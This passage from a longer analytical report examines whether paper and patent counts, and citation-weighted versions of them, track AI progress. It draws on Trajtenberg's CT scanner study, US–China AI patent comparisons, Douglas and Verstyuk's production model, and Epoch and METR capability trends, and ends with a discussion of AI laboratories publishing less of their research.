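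These policies applied to patents in general, so it's unclear how many AI patents they led to. But subsidies for applications are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since China's share of granted AI patents rose from 69.7% in 2023 to 74.2% in 2024, after those subsidies were supposed to have ended. Some of the 2024 patents will have come from earlier applications, though.

China would still rank first even if half of its 98,000 AI patents from 2024 would not exist without subsidies and targets. The remaining 49,000 would be about three times the American total and 60% of the reduced world total.

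However, patent counts are a poor measure of the patents' value. One sign of value is whether owners pay to protect an invention abroad. Nana Bianca's *Charted* reports that 7.3% of Chinese patents are filed internationally, but this figure deserves little weight because it comes secondhand from an Italian coworking company. Chinese firms may also need foreign patents less because their home market is so large.

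China has a large effect on the global trend. The number of AI patents granted worldwide grew by 8.2% in 2024. Combined with the national shares in the last two editions of the AI Index, that rate suggests that Chinese grants rose by about 15% while grants in the rest of the world fell by about 8%.

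## Are citation-weighted patents a better guide than patent totals?

Weighting patents by their citations should reduce the influence of trivial ones, including those filed only to collect a subsidy. It is hard to test whether the weighted count is a better measure of progress, because the test requires another measure that doesn't use patents. Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, produced such a measure for one technology, the computed tomography (CT) scanner.

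### The CT scanner study

The British company EMI developed the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and about 20 other companies soon competed with it. By 1985 almost 60% of American community hospitals with more than 100 beds had at least one. Trajtenberg collected all 456 US patents on CT scanners granted through 1986 and checked them against the manufacturers' patent lists.

His estimates of value came from Trajtenberg (1989), in *The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations*, which worked out what better scanners were worth from what hospitals chose to buy. The data covered the price and features of every scanner on the American market from 1973 to 1982, and more than 2,000 sales. From these he estimated how much hospitals cared about each feature, which gave every scanner *j* a score *φ<sub>j</sub>*. In this model, the probability that a hospital buys scanner *j* is

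$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{\phi_j}}{\sum_k e^{\phi_k}}$$

and the value to a hospital of being able to choose among all the scanners on sale in year *t* is

$$W_t = \frac{1}{\lambda_t}\ln\sum_j e^{\phi_{jt}}$$

where *λ<sub>t</sub>* converts scores into dollars. The value of a year's innovations is the increase in *W* since the year before. Suppose the only scanner on sale has a score of 1, and a better one with a score of 2 then comes out. The logarithm rises from 1 to about 2.31, so the new scanner is worth 1.31 divided by *λ* to each hospital. To get the total value, he multiplied this gain by the number of hospitals that benefited at the time or would benefit later. Manufacturers' profits don't appear in the estimates because they added up to roughly nothing over the period.

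Most of the value came early. The innovations of 1974 were worth about $6.9 billion in 1982 dollars, while those of 1978 were worth only $79 million. But patent applications kept rising until 1977. The table, based on the study's yearly figures, shows how much of each total had accumulated by the end of 1976.

| Measure | Share of the total up to 1982 reached by the end of 1976 |
|---|---|
| Value of innovations | 92% |
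| Citation-weighted patents | 60% |
| Research spending | 38% |
| Patents | 32% |

Trajtenberg weighted patents linearly, with one point for each patent and one for each citation from a later CT patent. He then compared both counts with value and with research spending. These are the correlations for patents owned by scanner manufacturers, allowing three months between a patent application and the resulting scanner, and five months between research spending and the application:

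| Count | Correlation with value | Correlation with research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Patent total | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Citation-weighted patents | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line prediction can account for. The weighted count accounts for 57% of the variation in value, and the patent total for less than 2%. The patent total accounts for 84% of the variation in research spending.

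To explain why patent totals follow spending, Trajtenberg compares patents to working papers in economics. The number of papers a department produces depends mainly on how many economists it employs, and is little guide to whether any of the papers are important. Similarly, a company with a research laboratory can get another patent without much difficulty. As more companies entered the CT market, they hired more researchers and filed more patents, although the largest improvements had already happened. The patent total also correlated with the number of companies in the market (0.86) and the number of hospitals buying their first scanner (0.91).

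An earlier version of the study, *Patents, Citations and Innovations* (Trajtenberg, 1987), found that important innovations lead to more research and therefore to more patents. For CT scanners, patent applications peaked three years after the value of innovations did. If AI follows the same pattern, a surge in AI patents may mean that a breakthrough happened several years earlier.

Older patents have had longer to collect citations, which could have produced the same result. To check, Trajtenberg calculated how many citations patents of each age would have received if each new patent's references had been chosen at random from all the earlier ones. The first CT patent, which Godfrey Hounsfield applied for in December 1971, would have received about six citations, but it received 72. The difference between the random and actual patterns was far too large to be due to chance, even without Hounsfield's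 patent.

He also tried giving highly cited patents extra weight by raising each patent's number of citations to a power. The power that fitted best was 1.3 for the value to an individual hospital, which makes 10 citations count as about 20, and 1.1 for the total value. Using 1.3 raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.81, which suggests that the most-cited patents are worth even more than their citation counts imply. But because he chose the power that best fitted ten years of data, the improvement would probably be smaller for another technology.

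### How far the result applies to AI

Ten years of data can't estimate a correlation very precisely. The weighted count's correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.94.

A declining trend can also produce a high correlation over such a short period. With patents from all owners included and no delay, the weighted count has a correlation of 0.59 with total value. An index that simply fell by one every year would have a correlation of 0.56 with the same values. Much of the weighted count's success may therefore come from both value and citations being high early on and low later.

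The result also depends very little on the original breakthrough. Without the 72 citations to Hounsfield's patent, the correlation would be 0.60 instead of 0.59. The yearly weighted count seems to track the improvements that followed the breakthrough, not the breakthrough itself. Citation counts for individual patents are better at identifying it, because Hounsfield's patent had almost three times as many citations as any other. As with papers, a forecaster looking for breakthroughs should start with the most-cited documents instead of adding up all the citations.

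CT scanners were also unusually easy to study, because they were a single kind of product with a few measurable features and one main kind of customer. Nobody could estimate the value of a year's AI research this way, because people use AI systems for too many different things. Trajtenberg chose CT scanners partly because he had already measured their value, and he warned that his conclusions came from a single case. He also had the benefit of hindsight, since the study covers patents applied for up to 1982 but includes citations from patents granted up to 1986. On average, citations came three years after the patent they referred to, so someone making the same calculation in 1976 would have had far fewer citations to count.

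### Citations and the value of companies

In *Market value and patent citations*, Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) tested patent citations on a much larger scale, using stock prices to measure value. They matched more than half a million patents to American manufacturing companies and compared each company's market value with the recorded value of its physical assets. This ratio, known as Tobin's *q*, rises when investors believe a company has something valuable, such as knowledge, besides its factories and equipment.

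The main equation is, in simplified form,

$$\log q = \log\left(1 + \gamma_1\frac{R}{A} + \gamma_2\frac{P}{R} + \gamma_3\frac{C}{P}\right) + \text{other factors}$$

where *A* is a company's assets, *R* its accumulated research spending, *P* its patents and *C* the citations to them. The three *γ* terms measure how much investors value research spending, getting more patents out of that spending, and getting more citations per patent. Hall and colleagues found that all three mattered. One extra citation per patent raised a company's market value by about 3%, and one extra patent per million dollars of research by about 2%.

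Most of the effect came from companies whose patents had very high average citation counts. The table compares their market value with that of companies averaging fewer than five citations per patent, after allowing for research spending and the number of patents.

| Average citations per patent | Market value |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | No higher |
| 7–10 | 10% higher |
| 11–20 | 35% higher |
| More than 20 | 54% higher |

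This supports weighting patents by citations, but research spending on its own explained market value best, followed by citations and then patents.

The effect of citations was much weaker in computers and communications, the industries closest to AI, than in pharmaceuticals. A single patent can protect a drug, while a computer may depend on dozens of patents with different owners. Computer companies often let competitors use their patented inventions in exchange for the right to use theirs, and the number of patents then matters more than how good each one is. The data are mostly from 1979 to 1988, but there is some reason to expect the same pattern in AI because AI products also combine many inventions.

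Investors care about what a patent is worth to its owner, which can differ greatly from its technical importance. Hall and colleagues found that citations from a company's own later patents raised the company's value more than citations from other companies did, especially if it had few patents. They suggest that a company that cites its own patents is profiting from its own discoveries, while outside citations may mean that competitors are benefiting. Outside citations are likely to matter more to a forecaster. Google's transformer was a foundational breakthrough partly because so many other companies built on it, but Google's share price reflects only what Google gained.

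A company's market value was also more closely related to the citations its patents would receive in the future than to those they already had. Investors apparently recognised many of the valuable inventions before the citations arrived. A forecaster who waits for citations may therefore learn what people who follow the technology closely already know.

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for AI patents in general. Investors paid a premium for them in both countries. This suggests that the patents have some value, but during a boom investors might pay more for anything related to AI.

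### What a patent citation means

Authors choose the references in their papers, but patent examiners have the final say over those in a patent. An examiner may add earlier patents that the inventor has never seen, and the applicant's lawyer also influences the list. Hall and colleagues describe a survey in which inventors explained how their patents related to the ones they cited. As many as half of the citations didn't seem to reflect any transfer of knowledge, and only a quarter showed a strong connection.

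Trajtenberg considers the examiner's involvement an advantage. Citations limit what the new patent covers and carry weight in court, so everyone involved has a reason to include the relevant patents and leave out the rest. An examiner's citation can also show that two inventions are technically similar even if the second inventor didn't know about the first. It is therefore useful for mapping a technology, but it is weak evidence that the later invention depended on the earlier one.

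Random errors of this kind largely cancel out in a large collection of patents, but differences between patent offices and changes over time do not. For example, the relationship between patents and company value weakened during the 1980s. Hall and colleagues think this was probably because the United States strengthened patent rights and companies started filing many more patents. A forecaster can't assume a citation means the same before and after such a change.

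Alongside the AI Index's figures on forward citations, Stanford HAI also warns that their relationship to technological impact isn't straightforward, and cites a 2021 paper in which Higham and co-authors question it.

Comparing the wording of patents avoids some of these problems. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) looks for patents whose text is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones. A simple version of such a score would divide a patent's average similarity to later patents by its average similarity to earlier ones. A patent with a similarity of 0.3 to later patents and 0.1 to earlier ones would score 3, while one equally similar to both would score 1. Huang's measure for ICLR papers uses a similar idea, but with citations instead of wording.

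Kelly and colleagues found that their measure predicts later citations and correlates strongly with market value. The measure doesn't depend on which patents an examiner chose to list, and it can identify an influential patent that later inventors failed to cite. But it can't be calculated until later patents exist, so it doesn't give forecasters immediate results. A patent could also score highly because it used a term before that term became fashionable.

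In a 2015 study of 28 technologies, Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee compared patent data with how fast each technology's performance was improving, which is closer to what an AI forecaster wants to measure. The average number of citations that a technology's patents received soon after publication correlated at 0.76 with its rate of improvement. Magee and Giorgio Triulzi later worked on predicting improvement rates from patents' positions in the citation network.

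This correlation is encouraging because the outcome is technical performance rather than profit. But it is a correlation across different technologies, so it could help a forecaster judge whether one field is improving faster than another without showing whether AI is improving faster this year than last. Similarly, in the studies Griliches reviewed, patents explained differences between companies much better than changes within the same company.

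### American and Chinese AI patents

Weighting by citations reverses the ranking of the two countries with the most AI patents. The figures are from Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted in 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
| AI patents still uncited after ten years | 19% | 44% |

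The two rows cover different periods, so dividing the second by the first is not a reliable way to compare citations per patent. It would suggest that the average American patent receives almost 11 times as many citations as the average Chinese one, but patents granted in 2024 had hardly any time to collect citations, and the American share of grants was much higher in earlier years.

A fairer comparison uses patents from the whole period. According to *Owning the Intelligence*, applicants in China held about 2.7 times as many of the AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023 as applicants in the United States. American patents received about 1.7 times as many citations in total as Chinese ones, or nearly five times as many per patent. This is a rough estimate, because the study assigns patents to countries differently and doesn't include 2024. Even so, the apparent American advantage shrinks by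 more than half.

Some of the remaining gap may come from how patents cite each other. Stanford HAI reports that patents in every country mostly cite patents from the same country (home bias). American applicants also have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier work, which probably makes their reference lists longer.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose two countries grant the same number of equally good patents, and 80% of the citations made by each country's patents go to domestic patents. Patents from country A list 20 references each, and those from country B list five. The average patent from A then receives 16 citations from A and one from B, for a total of 17, while the average patent from B receives four from each country, for a total of eight. Country A gets 68% of the citations although its patents are no better. Without home bias, patents from both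 countries would average 12.5 citations.

Home bias alone should help China, since most new AI patents are now Chinese and mainly cite other Chinese patents. The American lead therefore probably reflects longer reference lists, more influential patents, or both.

The share of uncited patents also has a timing problem. Only patents published by about 2014 can have gone uncited for ten years, so the right-hand end of Stanford HAI's curve depends on patents from before most of China's growth in patenting. Those patents may not represent the ones China grants today. A single citation also removes a patent from the uncited group, whether it came from an inventor who used the idea or from an examiner.

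One way to correct for long reference lists is to divide each citation by the length of the list it comes from. In the example, a citation from country A would count as 1/20 and one from country B as 1/5. The average patent in each country would then score 1, which is correct because the patents are equally good.

NCSES, the American government's statistics agency for science and engineering, uses an adjustment of this kind, described in Science-Metrix's *Patent and trademark indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026). The agency calculates what percentage of a country's patents are among the world's 1% most cited, after adjusting for age, technology and patent office. A country whose patents are of average influence would score 1.

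For AI patents, the United States' score fell from 2.74 in 2010 to 1.73 in 2021, while China's changed little and those of Japan and the European Union rose. American inventors still had more than their share of highly cited patents in 2021, so the American advantage isn't just a result of longer reference lists. Because the scores are relative, the American decline doesn't show that American inventions became worse or that AI research as a whole slowed down.

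Studies of patent text are more favourable to China. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) examined technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical. Using four text-based measures, it found that as the number of Chinese patents grew, their quality didn't decline relative to that of American patents. *Fact of the Week* (Ostertag, 2026) reports that Chinese patents gained ground on American ones in almost all of these technologies between 2006 and 2021.

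Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, used a language model to compare the abstracts of Chinese patents in all fields. Measured this way, the patents' average importance fell between 2000 and 2010 but has risen more recently. That doesn't fit the view that the growth in Chinese patents consists mainly of worthless ones. However, the growth itself could affect text-based measures, since a Chinese patent is now followed by far more Chinese patents that might resemble it.

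Sources even disagree about which country cites the other more. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that American patents often cite Chinese ones, while Chinese patents cite American ones much less. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of the study by Fang and colleagues, reports that Chinese AI inventors cite American frontier research far more intensively than Americans cite Chinese research. Both could be right if the AI Index counts every citation equally and American patents contain more citations. A forecaster trying to judge which country depends more on the other's research could reach either conclusion, depending on the source.

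Citation-based figures are also less current. NCSES waits at least three years before reporting highly cited patents, so the latest scores in its 2026 report are for patents granted in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

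## Do papers and patents rise in step with measured AI capability?

Papers, patents and AI capability have all grown for decades. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) plotted six measures of AI progress on one chart and asked whether a single economic model could explain them all.

For papers, they counted everything that Web of Science, a commercial database, files under "artificial intelligence". For patents, they searched for the same phrase in Espacenet, the European Patent Office's database. To measure capability, they used the rating of the best chess program, the best scores on a standard image recognition test and a standard language test, and their own index, which combines thousands of benchmarks.

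### An index of 8,858 benchmarks

Individual benchmarks saturate, so Douglas and Verstyuk built an index that keeps adding new ones. They used results from Papers With Code, a website that listed the best scores for each combination of a task and a dataset, such as translating a particular set of English sentences into German. In November 2024 the site had 8,858 usable combinations, but only 1,106 had ten or more results.

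When a system sets a new record, its improvement is

$$Z = \frac{\text{new score}}{\text{old record}} - 1$$

For error rates, where lower is better, *Z* is one minus the same fraction. Each day the index grows by

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i n_i Z_i}{\sum_i n_i}\times\frac{M}{N}$$

where the sums cover the benchmarks with a new record that day, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of results benchmark *i* has had so far, *M* is the number of new records, and *N* is the number of benchmarks that first appeared in the past year. Suppose one system raises a record from 80% to 84% on a benchmark with 30 results, and another raises a record from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with 10. The improvements are 5% and 20%, and their weighted average is 8.75%. If 1,000 benchmarks appeared in the past year, the index rises by 8.75% × 2/1,000, or about 0.02%.

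Because the formula divides by *N*, the index rises faster when researchers introduce fewer benchmarks. The index also isn't fully independent of the paper count, since researchers usually announce their records in papers. If more people test systems on more benchmarks, they will set more records, even if the leading systems aren't improving any faster.

### Where the exponent comes from

The model is a standard one in economics, called a Cobb-Douglas production function:

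$$Y = A K^{0.2} L^{0.8}$$

*Y* is an output such as the number of papers, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is their productivity. To estimate *K*, Douglas and Verstyuk divided each year's American spending on computers by the price of computing power, added up the results and subtracted depreciation. For *L*, they used the number of Americans working as computer scientists and systems analysts. Both figures include far more than AI, so the model works only if AI's share of each has stayed roughly constant.

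They set the exponents using economic theory instead of fitting them to the data. The theory predicts that, in a competitive market, the exponent for labour will equal the share of an industry's added value that goes to its employees. In American research and development companies that share was about 80% in 2017, which leaves 0.2 for computing power. (For the whole American economy, the exponent for capital is about 0.45.) They fitted only the average level of *A*, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope.

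An exponent of 0.2 means that extra computing power has a small effect. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, but output only doubles, because 32<sup>0.2</sup> is 2. Douglas and Verstyuk use this to explain why papers and patents have doubled about every ten years while computing power has doubled about every two. The calculation assumes that the number of researchers stays the same. If that number also doubled in a decade, output would grow about 3.5-fold and double every 5.6 years.

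### How well the model fits

| Measure | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| Papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess rating | 22 | 0.79 |
| Combined benchmark index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language test | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image recognition test | 12 | 0.66 |

R² is the share of a measure's variation that the model accounts for. These values look good, but it is easy to get a high R² for something that rises steadily. Suppose a measure grows at a constant rate *g* and a model predicts a constant rate *m*. With the averages lined up, as they are here,

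$$R^2 = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{g}\right)^2$$

A model that predicts only half the true growth rate therefore has an R² of 0.75, higher than the R² for three of the four capability measures. Douglas and Verstyuk's model easily outperforms a baseline that doubles every two years, but a straight line with a fitted slope would have been a harder test.

Papers and patents were mostly above the model's predictions in the early decades and usually below them in the last decade. Measured capability showed the opposite pattern, especially in chess. Performance on the benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, as did patents after 2012, but papers did not speed up in the same way.

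Douglas and Verstyuk think this is partly because AI's share of computing power has grown. The revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, equalled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. They also cite a finding that the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If *K* grew that fast, the model would predict that output doubles every 2.5 years, in line with the benchmarks. Faster growth in *K* is the most natural explanation for the rapid growth in capability, and it would improve the model's fit to every measure except papers.

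Doubling times are also hard to compare because capability, unlike papers, has no natural unit. Douglas and Verstyuk divide chess ratings by 400 and treat the result as a logarithm. If it is a natural logarithm, like the ones they use for papers and patents, a program's strength doubles with every 277 rating points. Under the usual chess formula, in which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one, it doubles with every 120. The choice of logarithm can therefore change the same programs' doubling time by more than a factor of two. It is safer to ask whether papers and capability speed up and slow down at the same times.

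### Patents and the Chinese share

With yearly growth *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). The AI Index totals give these rates:

| Count | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| AI patents granted | 2010–2024 | 28.6% | 2.8 years |
| AI papers | 2024 only | 6.3% | 11.3 years |
| AI patents granted | 2024 only | 8.2% | 8.8 years |

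The long-run figure for patents falls within the range of 2.5 to 3 years that Douglas and Verstyuk found for benchmarks, so a forecaster might conclude that patents track capability.

The match is probably a coincidence, because the world total combines two different trends. China received about 98,000 of the 2024 patents, and all other countries received about 34,000. If China had at most 20% of the 2010 total, its grants have doubled every two years or faster, while grants elsewhere have doubled every four to four and a half years. The worldwide rate therefore depends on how quickly China's patent system grew, and subsidies and government targets helped drive that growth.

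The highest-scoring model at the end of each year from 2022 to 2025 came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a table of model scores to December 2025. The best Chinese model scored 145, compared with 154 for the top model overall. If patents closely tracked frontier capability, we would expect them to have grown fastest where the frontier models came from.

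### Capability since 2022

The scores in that table are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The next table compares the best score at the end of each year with the AI Index growth rates.

| Year | Best model at year end | Score | Gain in the year | Growth in AI papers | Growth in AI patents granted |
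|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 9.6 | | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 7.2 | 19.7% | 29.6% |
| 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 16.5 | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 11.7 | Not in the 2026 edition | Not in the 2026 edition |

The gain in measured AI capability more than doubled in 2024, while growth in the numbers of papers and patents fell by about two-thirds or more. If each paper had contributed as much to capability in 2024 as in 2023, the 2024 gain would have been 7.6 points instead of 16.5.

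Two years of data are too few to answer the question, and most patents granted in 2024 come from applications filed well before then. But the counts gave no sign that AI was about to improve faster, and neither did the number of notable models. Stanford HAI shows that number falling from 119 in 2023 to 95 in 2025, though Epoch AI may still add models to the later years.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The slower rate is an average of a fast period and a near standstill. The best score rose by almost 17 points in the 15 months before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and then by only 1.5 points in the next 13 months. The early scores are also uncertain, with a range of 115 to 133 for GPT-4.

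Other capability measures also support a speed-up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or increased about sevenfold each year. Epoch AI found that the length began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

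Changing how AI capability is measured can change the trend, as it can with paper counts. METR's earlier set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful test, in which researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four capability measures. The best predictions overall came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and another to other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

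The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three accelerated, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and laboratories can train models on many problems. Progress in other kinds of work may have been slower.

The latest evidence comes from METR, which reported in November 2026 on 11 weeks of work with internal data from Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, since October 2025 Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's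 own research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The scores also come from tasks that are easy to verify, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. But if METR is right, a laboratory can roughly double its pace with AI doing more of the work, which would further weaken the link between progress and the number of people writing papers.

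### Why rising lines correlate

A high correlation between two things that both grow over time is poor evidence that they are connected. The table uses invented figures.

| Year | Papers (thousands) | Change | Capability score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 2 | 110 | +10 | 103 | +3 |
| 3 | 116 | +6 | 110 | +7 |
| 4 | 126 | +10 | 113 | +3 |
| 5 | 132 | +6 | 120 | +7 |
| 6 | 142 | +10 | 123 | +3 |

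The correlation between papers and capability is 0.98, because both rise every year. But capability rises most in the years when papers rise least, so the correlation between their yearly changes is −1. A forecaster who saw only the first correlation would wrongly expect capability to jump when papers do.

The R² of 0.93 for patents is weak evidence that patents and AI progress are linked. Almost anything that grew during the AI boom, such as data centre electricity use or conference ticket prices, would correlate with capability in the same way.

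### What a proper test would need

The count and the capability measure have to be comparable. An annual count of papers starts from zero each year, but a chess program keeps its rating from the year before. Douglas and Verstyuk relate each year's papers and patents to the same inputs that they use to explain the level of capability. It would make more sense to compare a year's papers with that year's gain in capability. Trajtenberg took this approach with CT scanner patents.

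Yearly gains can have a trend as well, so the test should look at how they change. One version is

$$\Delta G_t = a + b\,\Delta p_{t-k} + e_t$$

where *G<sub>t</sub>* is the gain in capability in year *t*, *p* is the logarithm of the number of papers, *k* is a delay in years and *e<sub>t</sub>* is random variation. The symbol Δ means the change since the year before. If *b* is positive when *k* is 2, a rise in paper growth tends to come two years before capability speeds up, which is what a forecaster hopes for. If *b* is positive only when *k* is negative, the papers come afterwards, as the CT scanner patents did.

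Papers and capability could still move together because they share a cause. More investment pays for more researchers, who write more papers, and for more computing power, which makes models better. Someone studying the causes of progress would have to separate these effects, but a forecaster doesn't need to if the papers appear before the better models. If they appear at the same time, the forecaster may as well look at the models directly.

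The main obstacle is a lack of data. The AI Index series for papers has 12 yearly totals, which give 11 yearly changes. With 11 independent pairs of observations, a correlation has to be about 0.6 or higher to pass the usual 5% significance test. But Epoch AI's capability index goes back only to December 2021, so only three of its yearly gains overlap with the paper totals, and those give just two changes in the gains. Two points always lie on a straight line, so their correlation would be perfect even if papers and capability were unrelated.

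METR's measurements start with models from 2019, which gives four changes up to 2024, so the correlation would have to be about 0.95 to be statistically significant. The data also have gaps because METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

Trying several delays makes a false positive more likely. Testing every delay from three years before to three years after takes seven tests. If the tests are independent and there is no real link, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 30%.

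Monthly data would help, since preprints have exact dates and companies release new models throughout the year. But ten years of monthly data contain less information than 120 independent observations, because each month resembles the one before. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.8 in both series, 120 months tell us about as much about the link between the series as 26 independent observations would, which is still much better than two or four.

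A test of the claim that citation-weighted counts are better than totals would have to weight papers by their citations. Douglas and Verstyuk give every paper and patent the same weight. Benson and Magee used patent citations, but they compared different technologies rather than following one over time. For AI, a citation-weighted test of the 2024 acceleration would also have to wait until that year's papers had collected enough citations.

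### Papers as a measure of effort

Some economists use paper counts to measure research effort rather than progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by research effort. They found that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They used the number of publications as one measure of effort in medical research, where it is hard to count the researchers working on each disease.

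The same calculation for AI shows progress per paper rising by almost half, which is unusual. Epoch AI's index was rising by about 8 points a year when researchers published about 203,000 AI papers a year, and by about 15 when they published about 258,000. AI research may have become more productive, but growth in computing power or important work that never appeared in a paper could also explain the increase. The size of the increase also depends on the scale of the index.

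Growth models use a more general equation, in which the growth rate of a technology is

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *Ȧ* is how fast it is rising, *R* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* shows how much extra effort helps, and *β* shows how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews ways of estimating such equations, with examples including software research.

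If effort grows at a steady rate *g<sub>R</sub>* and the technology at a steady rate *g<sub>A</sub>*, the right-hand side has to stay constant. That requires *λg<sub>R</sub>* = *βg<sub>A</sub>*, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Forecasts of transformative AI depend heavily on this ratio. If AI systems took over the research, effort might grow in proportion to *A*, making the growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. Each improvement would then speed up the next if the ratio were above 1, while progress would gradually slow down if it were below 1.

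Suppose that AI software improves by 40% a year and the number of papers grows by 10% a year. A modeller who uses papers to measure effort gets a ratio of software improvement to effort growth of 4 and predicts an explosion. But if effort actually grows by 50% a year, because laboratories hire more people and buy more computing power without publishing more, the ratio is 0.8 and the same model predicts a slowdown.

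## What do these indicators miss when leading laboratories publish less?

Companies build nearly all the AI models that Epoch AI lists as notable, but they now write few of the most-cited papers by themselves. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, industry wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021, 19 from 2022 and six from 2024. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, companies produced 87 and universities one, with most of the rest coming from collaborations between them. If companies have stopped publishing their most important work, a list of highly cited papers will omit much of the work that forecasters want to find.

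### Other explanations for the drop

Chance probably doesn't explain the drop. If companies had been equally likely to make the list in 2022 and 2024, the two counts would typically differ by four or five papers, but they differ by 13.

Part of the fall in industry's count may come from how joint papers are classified. The six industry papers in 2024 are by companies alone, because papers that companies write with universities have their own category. Google had authors on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft on five, so more than six papers had a company author. If company researchers have started working more with universities, industry's count would fall even if companies were publishing as much as before.

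Stanford HAI dates a paper by its latest version, which may give universities an advantage in its lists of highly cited papers. If a university group posts a preprint in spring 2023 and presents it at a conference in 2024, the paper counts as a 2024 paper but already has a year's worth of citations. A company report that first appears online in 2024 and never goes to a conference has had less time to collect them. Citation lag alone shouldn't favour universities, since it affects every paper from 2024. The dating method matters most for the newest list, so industry's count for 2024 could still rise.

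We would expect the drop if companies had become more secretive, but on its own it is weak evidence that they have. What companies disclose about individual models is more informative.

### What companies no longer disclose

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and listed its sources of training data. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, design, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report still counts towards the total number of AI papers and has thousands of citations, although nobody could use it to build GPT-4.

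Withholding technical details has become normal for the largest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased training code.

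Missing data can look like a plateau. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which probably understates the real growth because the leading companies have stopped reporting their counts. Epoch AI can often estimate the computing power used to train a model from the hardware or from the model's design and data. When it can't, it may infer the computing power from benchmark scores. Forecasters can't use estimates inferred from scores to test whether more computing power leads to higher scores, because the test would be circular.

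### Restrictions at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the article. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use, or results that made Google's Gemini model look bad. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

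Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind responded that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us. Both accounts could be true, since a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few most important ones.

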